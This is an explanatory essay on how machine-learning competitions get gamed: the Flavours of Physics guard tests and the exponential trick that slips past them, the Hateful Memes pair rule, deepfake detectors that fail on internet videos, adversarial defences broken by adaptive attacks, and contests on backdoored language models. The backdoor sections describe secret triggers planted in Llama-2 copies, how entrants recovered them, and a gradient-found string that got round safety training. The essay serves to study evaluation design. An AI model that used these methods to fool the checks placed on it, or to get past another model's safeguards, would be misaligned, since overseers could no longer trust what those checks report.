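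Nobody has ever seen the decay, so the organisers had to simulate the signal events. Most of the background events were real, taken from collisions in which the three particles' combined mass lies above or below the mass of the tau, where the decay can't occur. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, explain that a classifier can score well by learning to tell simulated events from real ones. That skill is useless in a real search, where every event is real. The organisers therefore wanted a classifier that didn't depend on flaws in the simulation.

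The score was an AUC for ranking signal above background, with extra weight on the region where few background events are mistaken for signal. A score of 1.0 meant perfect separation. An entry received a score only if it passed two guard tests.

The agreement test used a control channel, a well-understood decay of another particle for which LHCb had both real and simulated events. The organisers compared the share of real events with the share of simulated events that fell below each value of the classifier's output. The largest difference between the two shares had to be smaller than 0.09. For example, an entry failed if 40 percent of the simulated control events and 50 percent of the real ones fell below some value.

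The correlation test checked whether a classifier's output depended on the mass of the event. Physicists search for a new decay by selecting promising events and looking for a peak in their masses. A classifier that prefers events near the tau's mass can produce such a peak from background events alone. *Physics inspired ML* (Chakravarti, 2025) calls this effect sculpting. The test split the events into ranges of mass, measured how far the distribution of outputs in each range differed from the overall distribution, and averaged the results. The average had to be below 0.002.

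Before the contest, Blake, Bettler and colleagues (*Kaggle challenge from LHCb*, 2015) tried the checks on a few standard classifiers. When they added the mass to one classifier's training data, its correlation value rose from 0.006 to 0.062. They concluded that the checks would reject people who did "something strange (like add mass for training)", but none of the classifiers they tried had been built to get past the checks.

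### How to pass both tests and score 1.0

LHCb left the mass out of the test data, but a competitor who knew some physics could calculate it from the muons' momenta, or from how far the particle flew and how long it lived. The mass was valuable because the organisers had taken the background events from either side of the tau's mass, so nearly everything in the gap between them was signal. In *Data Doping* (Gaitan, 2016), a classifier that uses only the mass calculated from the momenta reaches a weighted AUC of 0.9975. The same algorithm reached only 0.85 from the raw measurements, because the mass affects them by about one part in 2,500, so a person had to supply the formula.

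Gaitan's recipe for winning starts by adding the mass and every other variable, including the badly simulated ones. The resulting classifier separates the events almost perfectly and fails both guard tests. The next step replaces each output p, a number between 0 and 1, with

p′ = 0.99 · p^5000 + 0.01 · R,

where R is a random number. Raising p to such a high power leaves only the most confident outputs standing. An output of 0.9999 becomes about 0.6, one of 0.999 becomes 0.007, and one of 0.99 becomes practically zero. The random term then shuffles everything near zero.

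The signal events have the right mass, so the classifier is almost certain about them, and their scores stay above the noise. The weighted AUC therefore hardly changes. The control events have the wrong mass, so both real and simulated ones get random scores, and the agreement test finds no difference between them. The background events also get random scores, which are unrelated to their mass, so the entry passes the correlation test too.

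| Classifier | Weighted AUC | Correlation (limit 0.002) | Agreement (limit 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaitan, mass and all variables | 0.999992 | 0.0848 | 0.2226 |
| The same, transformed | 0.999992 | 0.0014 | 0.0088 |
| Gaitan, data doping | 0.9893 | 0.0011 | 0.087 |
| Wójcik, without the mass | 0.9804 | 0.0011 | 0.058 |
| Wójcik, with the mass | 0.9998 | 0.0019 | 0.058 |

Gaitan calls the transformed classifier "useless for physics". A real search also has background events at the tau's mass, and this classifier would mark them as signal. In their contest summary, *"Flavours of Physics" challenge*, Likhomanneko, Chrząszcz and colleagues attribute an "exponential trick" to the first- and third-place entries. Those entries may have used a different formula from Gaitan's, but Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin confirm that the top teams reached 1.0 by getting around the checks this way.

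The fourth-place entry made less use of the mass. Wójcik (2015), in *Flavours of Physics*, built a classifier without the mass and then mixed in a small bonus, with a weight of 8.5 percent, for events close to the tau's mass. This cut the shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of more than 100. The correlation value rose to 0.00194, just under the limit, which suggests that Wójcik chose the weight and width of the bonus with the limit in mind. Because the correlation value is an average over ranges of mass, one range can have a large value without breaking the limit. If 99 ranges have a value of 0.001 and one has a value of 0.1, the average is still only 0.00199. Likhomanenko and colleagues later suggested using the largest value instead.

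Much of this gain came from the gap in the background sample, which resulted from how the organisers assembled the data. Even if the physics had been simulated perfectly, the mass would still have revealed the answer. The badly simulated variables also helped.

### Why a guard test becomes one more target

Louppe and Head (2016), in *Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier's performance in high energy physics applications*, show that a classifier can exploit the loophole without anyone looking for it. They constructed a small problem with three variables. X1 differs between simulated and real events but is unrelated to whether a real event is signal. X2 separates signal from background. X3 only distinguishes control events from contest events. They generated 2,000 small random decision trees and kept the one with the highest AUC among those that passed the agreement test.

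The selected tree had an AUC of 0.986 and an agreement value of 0.058, well within the limit. On real signal events, which are available here because the problem is invented, its AUC was only 0.910. The tree had used X1 to raise its score by exploiting the simulation's flaw, and X3 to behave differently on the control events.

The agreement test works only if a classifier that exploits flaws in the simulation also does so on the control channel. This is often true when people train classifiers without considering the test. But once a classifier must pass to get a score, competitors search for the highest-scoring one that passes. Exploiting the simulation raises the score, so the search favours classifiers that exploit it everywhere except on the control events. The more candidates competitors try, the more likely they are to find one, and LHCb had given them the scripts and data to check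 their own values before submitting.

Louppe and Head also describe a deliberate version of the method, in which a classifier learns to recognise control events, gives them random outputs, and exploits the simulation freely on all other events. Gaitan's transformation does this in a single formula. Louppe and Head wrote in an earlier set of slides, *Classification with a control channel*, that passing the agreement test "does not tell you anything" about a classifier. That is a slight overstatement, since the test did catch Gaitan's classifier before the transformation. The test catches careless entries, but a pass is weak evidence about an entry that someone selected because it passes.

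The organisers learned of the problem while the contest was running. An entry by Louppe and Head, which was not competing for a prize, stayed in first place for about a month. Likhomanneko and colleagues considered restarting with a new metric, but found it hard to state mathematically what a better check should require, so they warned participants on the forum instead. They later suggested an additional check that would compare a classifier's outputs on simulated signal and simulated control events. This would expose Gaitan's transformation, but an honest classifier might also treat the two decays differently. They added that it is "in general difficult to make it hack-proof". Entrants could also optimise against any new check with a published limit.

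### The Physics Prize

The organisers had foreseen that someone might get around the checks, so they set up a separate Physics Prize. A committee of LHCb physicists would give it to the model most useful to the experiment, whatever its rank. *Physics Prize* (Chrząszcz, 2015) lists the criteria, which include simplicity, computing needs and suitability for regular use. The organisers examined the top 20 entries, found several that did not use the trick, and gave two prizes of $2,000 each to Gaitan and Alexander Rakhlin.

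Gaitan won for a method called data doping, which adds about 4,000 simulated control events to the training data and labels them as background. A classifier that treats signs of simulation as evidence of signal misclassifies these events, so training discourages it from using those signs. A complex enough classifier could still use them if it first learned to recognise control events, so Gaitan also limited the classifier's complexity and left out the mass. The method scored 0.9893, too low to compete with entries that used the tricks. Gaitan avoided the tricks but still tuned the amount of doping against the agreement test, which was meant as a safeguard, so the method's agreement value of 0.087 is close to the limit of 0.09.

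Rakhlin trained one set of neural networks on the main task and then a further network to adjust their output until it passed both tests. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin report that this lowered performance on the contest events only in the third decimal place. They count the solution among the physically sound ones, and the committee praised it for carrying information from the control channel over to the signal. But Louppe and Head's argument suggests that if the adjustment mainly changed the outputs on control events, any dependence on simulation flaws elsewhere would have remained. There are no real signal events on which to test this.

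### A runner with a simplified body

In the 2017 Learning to Run challenge, 442 teams wrote controllers for the muscles of a simulated human body, which had to run as far as possible past obstacles in ten seconds. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge*, compared the simulated movements with those of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The simulated runners swung their hips through a wider range than people do. Their knees were too bent when the foot landed, and they bent their knees furthest about 80 percent of the way through each stride, compared with 65 percent in people.

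The organisers tentatively attribute the hip movement to the model, whose legs move only forwards and backwards, whereas a person can also swing a leg slightly outwards to clear the ground. The simplified body may therefore have required the odd movement instead of merely permitting it. The comparison also doesn't show that a human body couldn't run this way. Part of the difference may come from speed, since the top score of 46 metres means an average of about 4.6 metres per second. Kidziński and colleagues don't describe any of this as gaming, and the evidence is too weak to call it that.

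They do document a fault in the scoring. To discourage movements that would injure a real runner, the score subtracted a penalty for strain on the ligaments, which resist extreme joint angles:

score = distance − λ · ∫ √L dt,

where L is the sum of the squared ligament forces. The organisers set λ to 10⁻⁷, far lower than they had planned, by mistake. A runner with √L at a constant 1,000 for the full ten seconds would lose 10⁻⁷ × 10,000, or 0.001 metres. A penalty of one millimetre can't have discouraged anyone. Whether the correct value would have produced more natural running is unknown, since nobody has published a comparison.

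### How people could have noticed

A score of 1.0 should have raised suspicion in Flavours of Physics, where the classifiers that avoided the mass reached 0.98 or 0.99. Wójcik's 0.9998 was almost as suspicious, but only someone who knew what an honest entry could achieve could have recognized that. Flatland's rules allow a rough estimate of the best honest score. Laurent and colleagues approximate the shortest route as w + h, so an unobstructed train in the invented example needs about 60 of the 520 steps, and a score much better than −0.12 would be worth checking. Learning to Run had no such reference point, because nobody knew how far the simulated body could run.

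In Flatland, a second metric revealed the problem, because the share of trains that arrived was low despite the high score. Competitors had no reason to improve that share at the time, since it didn't affect the ranking. In Flavours of Physics, the guard tests served as the second metric, but high-scoring entries passed them because competitors had made sure they would.

When behaviour is visible, watching it is the simplest check. Learning to Run's leaderboard showed an animation of each participant's best run next to the score, so anyone could see a strange gait, although identifying what was strange about it required measurements of real runners. In Flatland, a replay would have shown episodes ending with trains still on the track. A physics classifier has no visible behaviour, but the organisers knew the mass of every test event and could have plotted the classifier's outputs against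 it. For an entry like Gaitan's, that plot would show noise at every mass except the tau's.

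## Clues left by the way test data were made

In Flavours of Physics, a gap in the background sample revealed which events were signal. That gap is a construction clue, a pattern that comes from how the test was built and doesn't appear in real use.

In the invented contest on threats, the full stop that marked harmless messages is another clue left by the way the test data were made. An entry that has instead memorised particular test messages has overfitted. If the file names of the threats end in "threat", the organisers have leaked the answers.

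Testing on new messages from the same two websites would expose the memorising, and renaming the files would fix the leak, but the full stop would remain a usable clue until the organisers rebuilt the dataset. A hidden test set therefore does not protect against this kind of clue if the organisers build it in the same way as the public data.

### Hateful memes and their harmless twins

Entrants in Facebook's 2020 Hateful Memes Challenge had to build software to classify memes (pictures with captions) as hateful or not. This is difficult because the picture and the caption can each be harmless on their own. In an invented example, the caption "time to take out the rubbish" is harmless over a picture of bin bags but hateful over a picture of refugees.

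A model that reads only captions could do fairly well if certain words are common in hateful memes. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes how the organisers tried to block this shortcut by adding "benign confounders". For a hateful meme, they looked for a different picture or caption that would make it harmless. When the hateful and harmless versions share a caption, a model that reads only the caption has to give both the same score, so it can't tell which one is hateful.

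*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that 40 percent of the memes in the evaluation data were hateful only when picture and caption were combined. Another 40 percent were confounders, half with a changed picture and half with a changed caption, so there was an average of one harmless confounder for each such hateful meme. The final test set had 2,000 memes and included new confounders, some of which the organisers chose because VisualBERT, an existing model for pictures and text, had misclassified them.

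Pairs of memes with the same picture and different captions created a new clue, because one meme in each test-set pair is probably hateful and the other is probably not. A competitor can compare a model's scores for the two memes, then raise the higher score and lower the other.

Suppose a classifier scores two pairs of twins. It gives the hateful meme 0.8 and the harmless one 0.7 in the first pair, and 0.4 and 0.3 in the second. It ranks both pairs correctly, but it also scores the first pair's harmless meme above the second pair's hateful one. Three of the four possible comparisons between a hateful and a harmless meme are therefore correct, and the AUC is 0.75. If the competitor changes the higher score in each pair to 0.9 and the lower to 0.1, the AUC rises to 1.0, although the classifier is no better at recognising hate.

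More generally, suppose that every meme has one twin and that the classifier ranks a fraction q of the pairs correctly. After this change, a hateful meme has the high score with probability q, and a harmless meme from another pair has the low score with probability q. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

q² + ½ · 2q(1 − q) = q.

The trick helps whenever the classifier ranks twins more accurately than unrelated memes. That is plausible because twins share a picture or a caption, so whatever misleads the classifier about the shared part affects both twins' scores.

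It also undermines the reason for adding the confounders, because a model choosing between two captions on the same picture can ignore the picture and pick the nastier caption. Where a hateful meme has one twin with the same picture and another with the same caption, a competitor may not need a classifier, because the hateful meme is the only one of the three that shares its picture with one meme and its caption with another.

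### What the rules said and what the review changed

The trick became public on the contest's forum at the end of the second phase, which decided the prizes. VictorCallejas pointed out in *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?* that some teams had an AUC of around 0.90, while Facebook's best baseline had 0.71 and people had 0.82. The post listed several possible explanations, including a search for repeated pictures and captions. Another competitor then described the pair rule and said that a team could apply it by building a model that compares pairs or just by editing the file of predictions.

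Critics in the thread argued that nobody posts memes in hateful and harmless pairs, so the method would be useless to Facebook. A defender of the trick asked them to point to the rule it broke. Another competitor agreed that it went against the spirit of the contest but thought the organisers were responsible for the incentives.

DrivenData, which hosted the contest, posted rules with the first phase that did not require entries to judge each meme separately. The rules did allow the organisers to disqualify an entry that appeared "purposely designed to circumvent these Competition Rules or the spirit of the Competition". The organisers therefore had grounds to disqualify entries that used the pair rule, but competitors had no clear warning that it was forbidden.

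A competitor who had defended the trick asked for another round with no repeated pictures or captions and an explicit rule that all predictions be independent. This person quoted a speaker-recognition contest that already had such a rule. Facebook and DrivenData included one in their next joint contest, the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, in which entries had to find copies of pictures in a large collection. DrivenData's published rules required entries to judge every pair of images on its own and forbade them to use statistics from any other images. Qi explains in *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge* that the rules on data use were meant to ensure that solutions would work on new images.

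After promising to check the top Hateful Memes entries, the organisers announced in *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?* that they had updated the leaderboard "based on a review of the top eligible scores". The best final score was 0.845, according to Meta AI, and the top five ranged from 0.79 to 0.84 in DrivenData's summary. If the forum's figure of about 0.90 is right, the review must have removed or changed the highest entries. The announcement doesn't give the reason, which could have been a breach of the pair rule, another violation or a failure to supply the required documents.

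The final scores also look less superhuman when measured by accuracy. The five winning entries classified 70 to 75 percent of the memes correctly, while VictorCallejas puts human accuracy at 84 percent.

One possible violation was pseudo-labelling, a standard technique in which a team runs its model on unlabelled data and then trains the model on its own answers. In *Pseudo labeling*, ngcferreira asked whether this was allowed on the test memes. DrivenData answered that it broke the dataset licence and that competitors should treat the test set as "unseen". Another competitor replied that their team had been training that way for a month. Pseudo-labelling fits a model to particular test memes, so any unfair advantage it brings is a form of overfitting and shrinks on a fresh set, whereas the pair rule would have worked just as well on a fresh set with new twins.

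The pair rule is specification gaming. It doesn't help when memes arrive one at a time, as Facebook's description of the task implied they would, and the next contest's rules banned this kind of comparison. The team that used it may not have been dishonest, because the rules were ambiguous.

The organisers could have kept the confounders without creating the clue by putting one randomly chosen meme from each group into the test set and keeping the others private. A caption alone would still have been a poor guide to the answer, and competitors would have had no memes from the same group to compare. This would have required a smaller test set or more work to collect enough groups.

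### Deepfakes from paid actors and from the internet

During the forum argument, one competitor said Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge was better designed because it kept its final test set hidden. Entrants in that contest built software to recognise videos with swapped faces. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers filmed paid actors and used several face-swapping methods to produce more than 100,000 fake clips.

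The public leaderboard used 4,000 clips of this kind, with actors who didn't appear in the training data. The final ranking used 10,000 clips that competitors never saw. Half came from the same production process, again with new actors, and the other half came from the internet.

Entries gave each clip a probability of being fake, and the score was the log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that an entry gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. An entry that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.693, and a single confident mistake, with p = 0.01, costs 4.6. The five winning teams did far worse on the internet videos:

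| Team | Organisers' videos | Internet videos | All hidden videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |

The organisers built their half of the hidden set almost exactly like the public test set, but added a few new visual effects and left out one of the face-swapping methods. The difference between the winners' scores on the two halves is therefore a fair estimate of how much worse they did on real videos than on the public kind. Their average log loss rose from 0.19 on the organisers' half to 0.68 on the real videos, so the typical probability they gave the correct answer (the geometric mean) fell from 83 to 51 percent.

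The entries retained some skill on internet videos, where the best AUC was 0.734, well above guessing. The log loss was therefore poor partly because the models were too confident. Dolhansky and colleagues take this as evidence that training on their dataset helps with real deepfakes. The training helps, but not enough for most uses. If the winning model were set to catch 90 percent of the fakes among the internet videos, 46 percent of the clips it flagged would be genuine.

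The order of the five teams almost reverses between the two halves. NTechLab is best on the organisers' videos and worst on the internet videos. Selection explains most of this reversal. All five teams have nearly the same total, so a team that is ahead on one half must be behind on the other. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that skill at one harms the other. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that those that did better on the organisers' videos also tended to do better on internet videos.

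*DFGC 2021* (2021), the report on a later deepfake contest, retested the two best models. They did well on Celeb-DF, a dataset from another group, but poorly on internet videos and even worse on the new contest's test data, which included new face-swapping methods and deliberate attempts to fool detectors. The models could therefore detect some fakes made outside Facebook's production process, but they didn't generalize far beyond familiar kinds.

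The drop is a failure to generalise, not specification gaming. Gaming requires a high score, and these entries lost points for every internet video they got wrong. The drop isn't overfitting to the test cases either, since the models did well on new actors. If the final ranking had used only the organisers' videos, a model that relied on traces of how those videos were made could have won with a score of about 0.17 and been of little use on real-world videos. That would have been specification gaming, and adding internet videos to the hidden set prevented it.

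One fault in the training data could hurt competitors rather than help them. Fakes made up 84 percent of the training clips but only half of the test clips. An entry that learned only the training proportion, and answered 0.84 for every clip, would have scored about 1.0, much worse than the 0.69 it would have got by always answering 0.5. About 40 percent of the final submissions scored worse than 0.69, and some of them may have made a milder version of this mistake.

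The organisers also planted a false clue. The rules banned training on YouTube data, so the organisers put the logo of YouTube deepfake channels on some of the genuine hidden videos and on none of the fakes. A model that had learned from such channels to associate the logo with fakes would label these videos as fake, revealing where its training data came from.

Recent contests add other safeguards. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), the organisers released the test set 24 hours before the deadline, allowed one submission, and then ran the leading entries on an unseen private set. The ranking hardly changed, so the organisers saw no reason to suspect overfitting to the public test. The stable ranking is good evidence against overfitting, and it would also be evidence against reliance on clues left by the way the test data were made if the private videos were made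 by a different process. If both sets contained the same clue, however, the ranking would have stayed stable anyway.

### Finding a trigger without finding the planted one

Organisers of backdoor contests face an additional difficulty, because they know what they planted and must decide whether competitors have to find that or just any input that works. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, run by the Center for AI Safety, measured both. The organisers trained language models to produce particular target strings in response to secret prompts, called triggers. Competitors received the models and the target strings and had to work out the triggers.

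One measure, recall, compares the submitted triggers with the planted ones by counting the short runs of words they have in common. The other, called REASR (reverse-engineering attack success rate), measures how well the submitted triggers make the model produce the target. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes one entrant's results, compares several methods:

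| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, best run | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences in the style of the example triggers | not given | 0.14 |
| UAT (baseline) | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GBDA (baseline) | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ (baseline) | 0.052 | 0.105 |

GCG starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens (words or pieces of words), using the model's gradients to find swaps that make the target more likely. It almost always got the model to produce the target, but its recall was only 0.027 above that of random sentences, about 3 percent of the distance from random to perfect. Other entrants also had low recall. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the best in the contest at about 0.16 and describes it as comparable to random sampling.

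The two results are compatible because many different inputs can lead to the same output. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and triggers are ten tokens long. There are then about 10⁴⁷ possible triggers. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ makes the model produce the target, ten million triggers work, and the organisers planted one of them. A search that stops at any working trigger has almost no chance of finding the planted one.

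The random sentences also show a small clue left by how the test data were made. Competitors had examples of planted triggers, so they knew what the organisers' triggers looked like. Guessing in that style, without examining the model, gave a higher recall than the three baselines that did examine it. The recall of 0.14 comes from accidental matches of common word sequences, so it does not indicate partial success.

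High REASR with low recall isn't gaming as long as a team claims only that it can force the output. Any trigger that works is useful to someone checking whether a model can produce a dangerous string. But a defender needs the attacker's actual trigger to block it or find out who planted it, because filtering out a substitute would leave the real one working.

A working string also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because a gradient search may be able to force the same output from a model that nobody has tampered with. To support a claim of detection, a team would have to show that the same search succeeds less often or takes more effort on comparable clean models. The contest made the search easier than it would be in practice by supplying the target strings, since a defender usually doesn't know what an attacker wants the model to say.

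The 2026 work concludes from the gap that existing methods may not be suitable for reliably auditing models. It also hypothesizes that the gap grows with model size. The low recall may partly reflect the search method, because GCG searches for any strings that work, whether or not they resemble the planted ones.

### Five models with a common origin

A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, dropped recall from the score. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe training five copies of Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. Each copy also had a backdoor that made it comply when a request ended with a secret string. Competitors had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible.

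A separate reward model rated the answers, with lower numbers for more harmful ones, and the score was the sum of the five averages. Of 12 valid submissions, these were the best three:

| Entry | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
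| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

The two leading teams looked for the triggers by comparing the five models with one another. A language model represents each token by an embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often. The organisers had put each model's trigger into a quarter of its training data. The models started with the same embeddings and otherwise learned from the same data, so a token whose embedding differed strongly between one model and the other four was probably part of that model's trigger.

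TML compared each of the five models with the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four of a model's lists. Out of 32,001 tokens, this left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, the number of possible five-token strings falls from about 3 × 10²² to under a billion. TML then tried random replacements and kept those that made the answers worse.

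Mitka ranked tokens by their average difference from the other four models and found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice". For another model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. A month before the deadline, the organisers had revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, so Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The planted trigger was the same with an exclamation mark at the end.

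The results suggest how much comparing the models helped. Cod, which finished third, didn't compare them. It used sample answers from an earlier poisoned model to search for strings that made harmful answers more likely. Cod was only 1.6 points behind Mitka on the first four models combined, but on the fifth it found nothing useful and fell another 7.6 points behind. No team outside the top two scored better than −1.2 on that model. The teams also differed in skill and computing power, so comparing the models may not explain the whole gap.

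Rando and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real defender would have several models that started from the same embeddings but were trained on different poisoned data. They call for methods that work without such models, or for ways to compare models whose embeddings differ. A defender might still have the original model from before the safety training, and comparing against it would give part of the advantage. But that comparison would also pick up tokens whose embeddings changed for reasons unrelated to the poisoning, such as words that are common in all safety training. Comparing five models trained on nearly the same data cancels most of those changes.

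The heavy poisoning probably also made the clue stronger. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25 percent of the data, though they note that 5 percent is enough for a successful attack, and they leave open whether the winning methods would work at lower rates.

If the contest was meant to find out whether developers can detect backdoors in their own models, comparing the models with each other counts as gaming under the second-measure test, because it can't help a defender who has only one suspicious model. Nobody did anything wrong, since the rules allowed the comparison, the teams explained it, and the organisers gave them prizes. TML's result also didn't depend entirely on the comparison. Models 1 and 4 often refused requests in nearly the same words, so the team could also use gradients to look for strings that made this refusal less likely.

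That method produced a string for model 4 that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made the answers more harmful, with a score of −7.1. Mitka had recovered the same model's trigger exactly and scored −5.2. A new way around the model's safety training thus earned more credit than finding the backdoor. This is consistent with the organisers' request for the most harmful string, but a high score alone doesn't show that a team found the planted trigger.

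### Clean models as a control

Both of these contests told competitors that every model had a backdoor. A defender usually has to decide whether a model has one, and a contest that tests this needs both clean and poisoned models. Differences in how organisers produce the two groups can then help competitors tell them apart.

Suppose organisers train 100 clean models with 20 passes over the data. To save time, they make 100 poisoned models by copying the clean ones and training the copies for five more passes on data that includes the trigger. The extra training makes the weights slightly larger on average. A detector that only measures the size of the weights could separate the two groups almost perfectly, on both the public models and a hidden set, without finding any triggers.

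TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, kept testing separate from the development of detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists test and evaluation teams from the standards institute NIST and three research laboratories. An independent testing team can keep the answers secret, but secrecy wouldn't remove a clue like the one in the invented example. To remove it, the organisers would have to give the clean models five extra training passes too, on ordinary data. A detector that flagged those clean models would be detecting extra training instead of backdoors.

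## Robustness tested only against the attacks entered

The organisers of a backdoor contest plant the triggers, but competitors in a tournament on adversarial examples supply both the attacks and the defences. A defence's score in such a tournament therefore depends on which attacks other people enter. The methods used by the winner and runner-up of a 2017 tournament looked strong there, but within seven months researchers who had studied them cut the methods' accuracy to zero.

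### What the attacker may change and know

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a king penguin that a neural network classifies as a chihuahua after such a change.

A claim that a model resists inputs altered to fool it means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, permitted changes and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Contests often limit how much each pixel can change. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, so under a limit of 16 the attacker can turn a value of 100 into anything from 84 to 116. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and its defence, while a black-box attacker lacks that access but may be able to send the model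 inputs and see its answers.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Researchers designed such attacks against the winning grid agents.

### The 2017 tournament

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which Google Brain organised for the NIPS machine-learning conference. Entries in the first of its three tracks altered images to make an unknown classifier give any wrong answer, and entries in the second tried to produce a specified wrong answer. Entries in the third were classifiers that had to label the altered images correctly. The final round had 91 attacks of the first kind, 65 of the second and 107 defences.

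The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs and every defence on the resulting images. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly set the most a pixel could change to 4, 8, 12 or 16, and their software reduced any larger change to that limit, so attackers couldn't gain by exceeding it. Attackers also couldn't see or query the defences, and their programs had an average of five seconds per image.

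A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks and images:

score = (number of correct labels) / (number of attacks × number of images).

The winner labelled 691,044 images correctly and scored 95.3 percent, which implies a total of 725,000 images, or 5,000 from each of 145 attacks. The organisers left out attacks that crashed or ran out of time. Each remaining attack counted for less than 0.7 percentage points of the score, so a defence that mislabelled every image from the strongest attack and no others would have scored 99.3 percent.

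After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most:

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
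| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The defence with the best worst-case score finished 24th. Under averaging, a defence earns credit for every weak attack it stops. Suppose a defence scores 0 percent against one strong attack and 95 percent against each weak one. Its average is 85.5 percent with nine weak attacks and 94 percent with 99, although a real attacker would use the strong one.

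Even the worst-case column can overstate a defence's robustness. If one attack fools a defence on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the worst-case accuracy is 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it, though this would still cover only the attacks somebody had thought of.

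### Cleaning the image and resizing it at random

TSAIL's defence tried to remove the alteration before the classifier saw the image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained networks to restore the original pixels, but this was a poor target. In one test with a limit of 16, one network left less than half as much pixel error as another, but the classifier got only 13.8 percent of its images right, compared with 36.7 percent for the other network. The little noise that remained grew as it passed through the classifier. The team therefore trained its denoiser to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the original.

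The runner-up, iyswim, resized each image at random and placed it at a random position within a blank border. Xie and colleagues reasoned that this would destroy the fine structure that adversarial alterations depend on. The entry averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image. Its network, which was the organisers' baseline, had been trained on adversarial examples. It came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which reports 97.9 percent accuracy for it on unaltered test images.

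Both ideas helped in the tournament. The random versions raised the baseline's average by 15 points and its worst case from 1.9 to 25.2 percent.

### What remained after an adaptive attack

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the denoiser with the code and trained models that its developers had released. With a limit of 4, the smallest in the tournament, accuracy fell to 0 percent. They could also make the classifier give a preselected wrong answer every time. An existing attack worked without modification once it took the denoiser into account.

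In Xie and colleagues' own tests of random resizing, the strongest attack left a standard network with 32.8 percent accuracy. They had considered a stronger attack, which accounts for all 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to work through every combination. With a perturbation limit of about 8, they reduced the accuracy to 0 percent.

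This second test didn't use the exact contest entry, which had the specially trained network behind the random step. The entry might have kept some accuracy, but the network probably wouldn't have helped much, because one attack in the tournament had already cut the network's accuracy to 1.9 percent when it was used alone.

### How hidden gradients make a defence look strong

Many attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail, even though altered images that fool the classifier still exist.

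Suppose a classifier is 70 percent sure that a picture shows a penguin, and a small change to the picture would lower this to 69 percent. An attacker who sees those numbers can tell that the change helps. If the developer rounds the output to yes or no, the same change has no visible effect and the gradient is zero. The classifier still makes the same mistakes, but the usual gradient-based search no longer finds them.

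Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. Randomness can also cause it, because the gradient for one random version of an image is a poor guide to the next. They examined nine methods from a 2018 conference whose developers claimed white-box security. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly.

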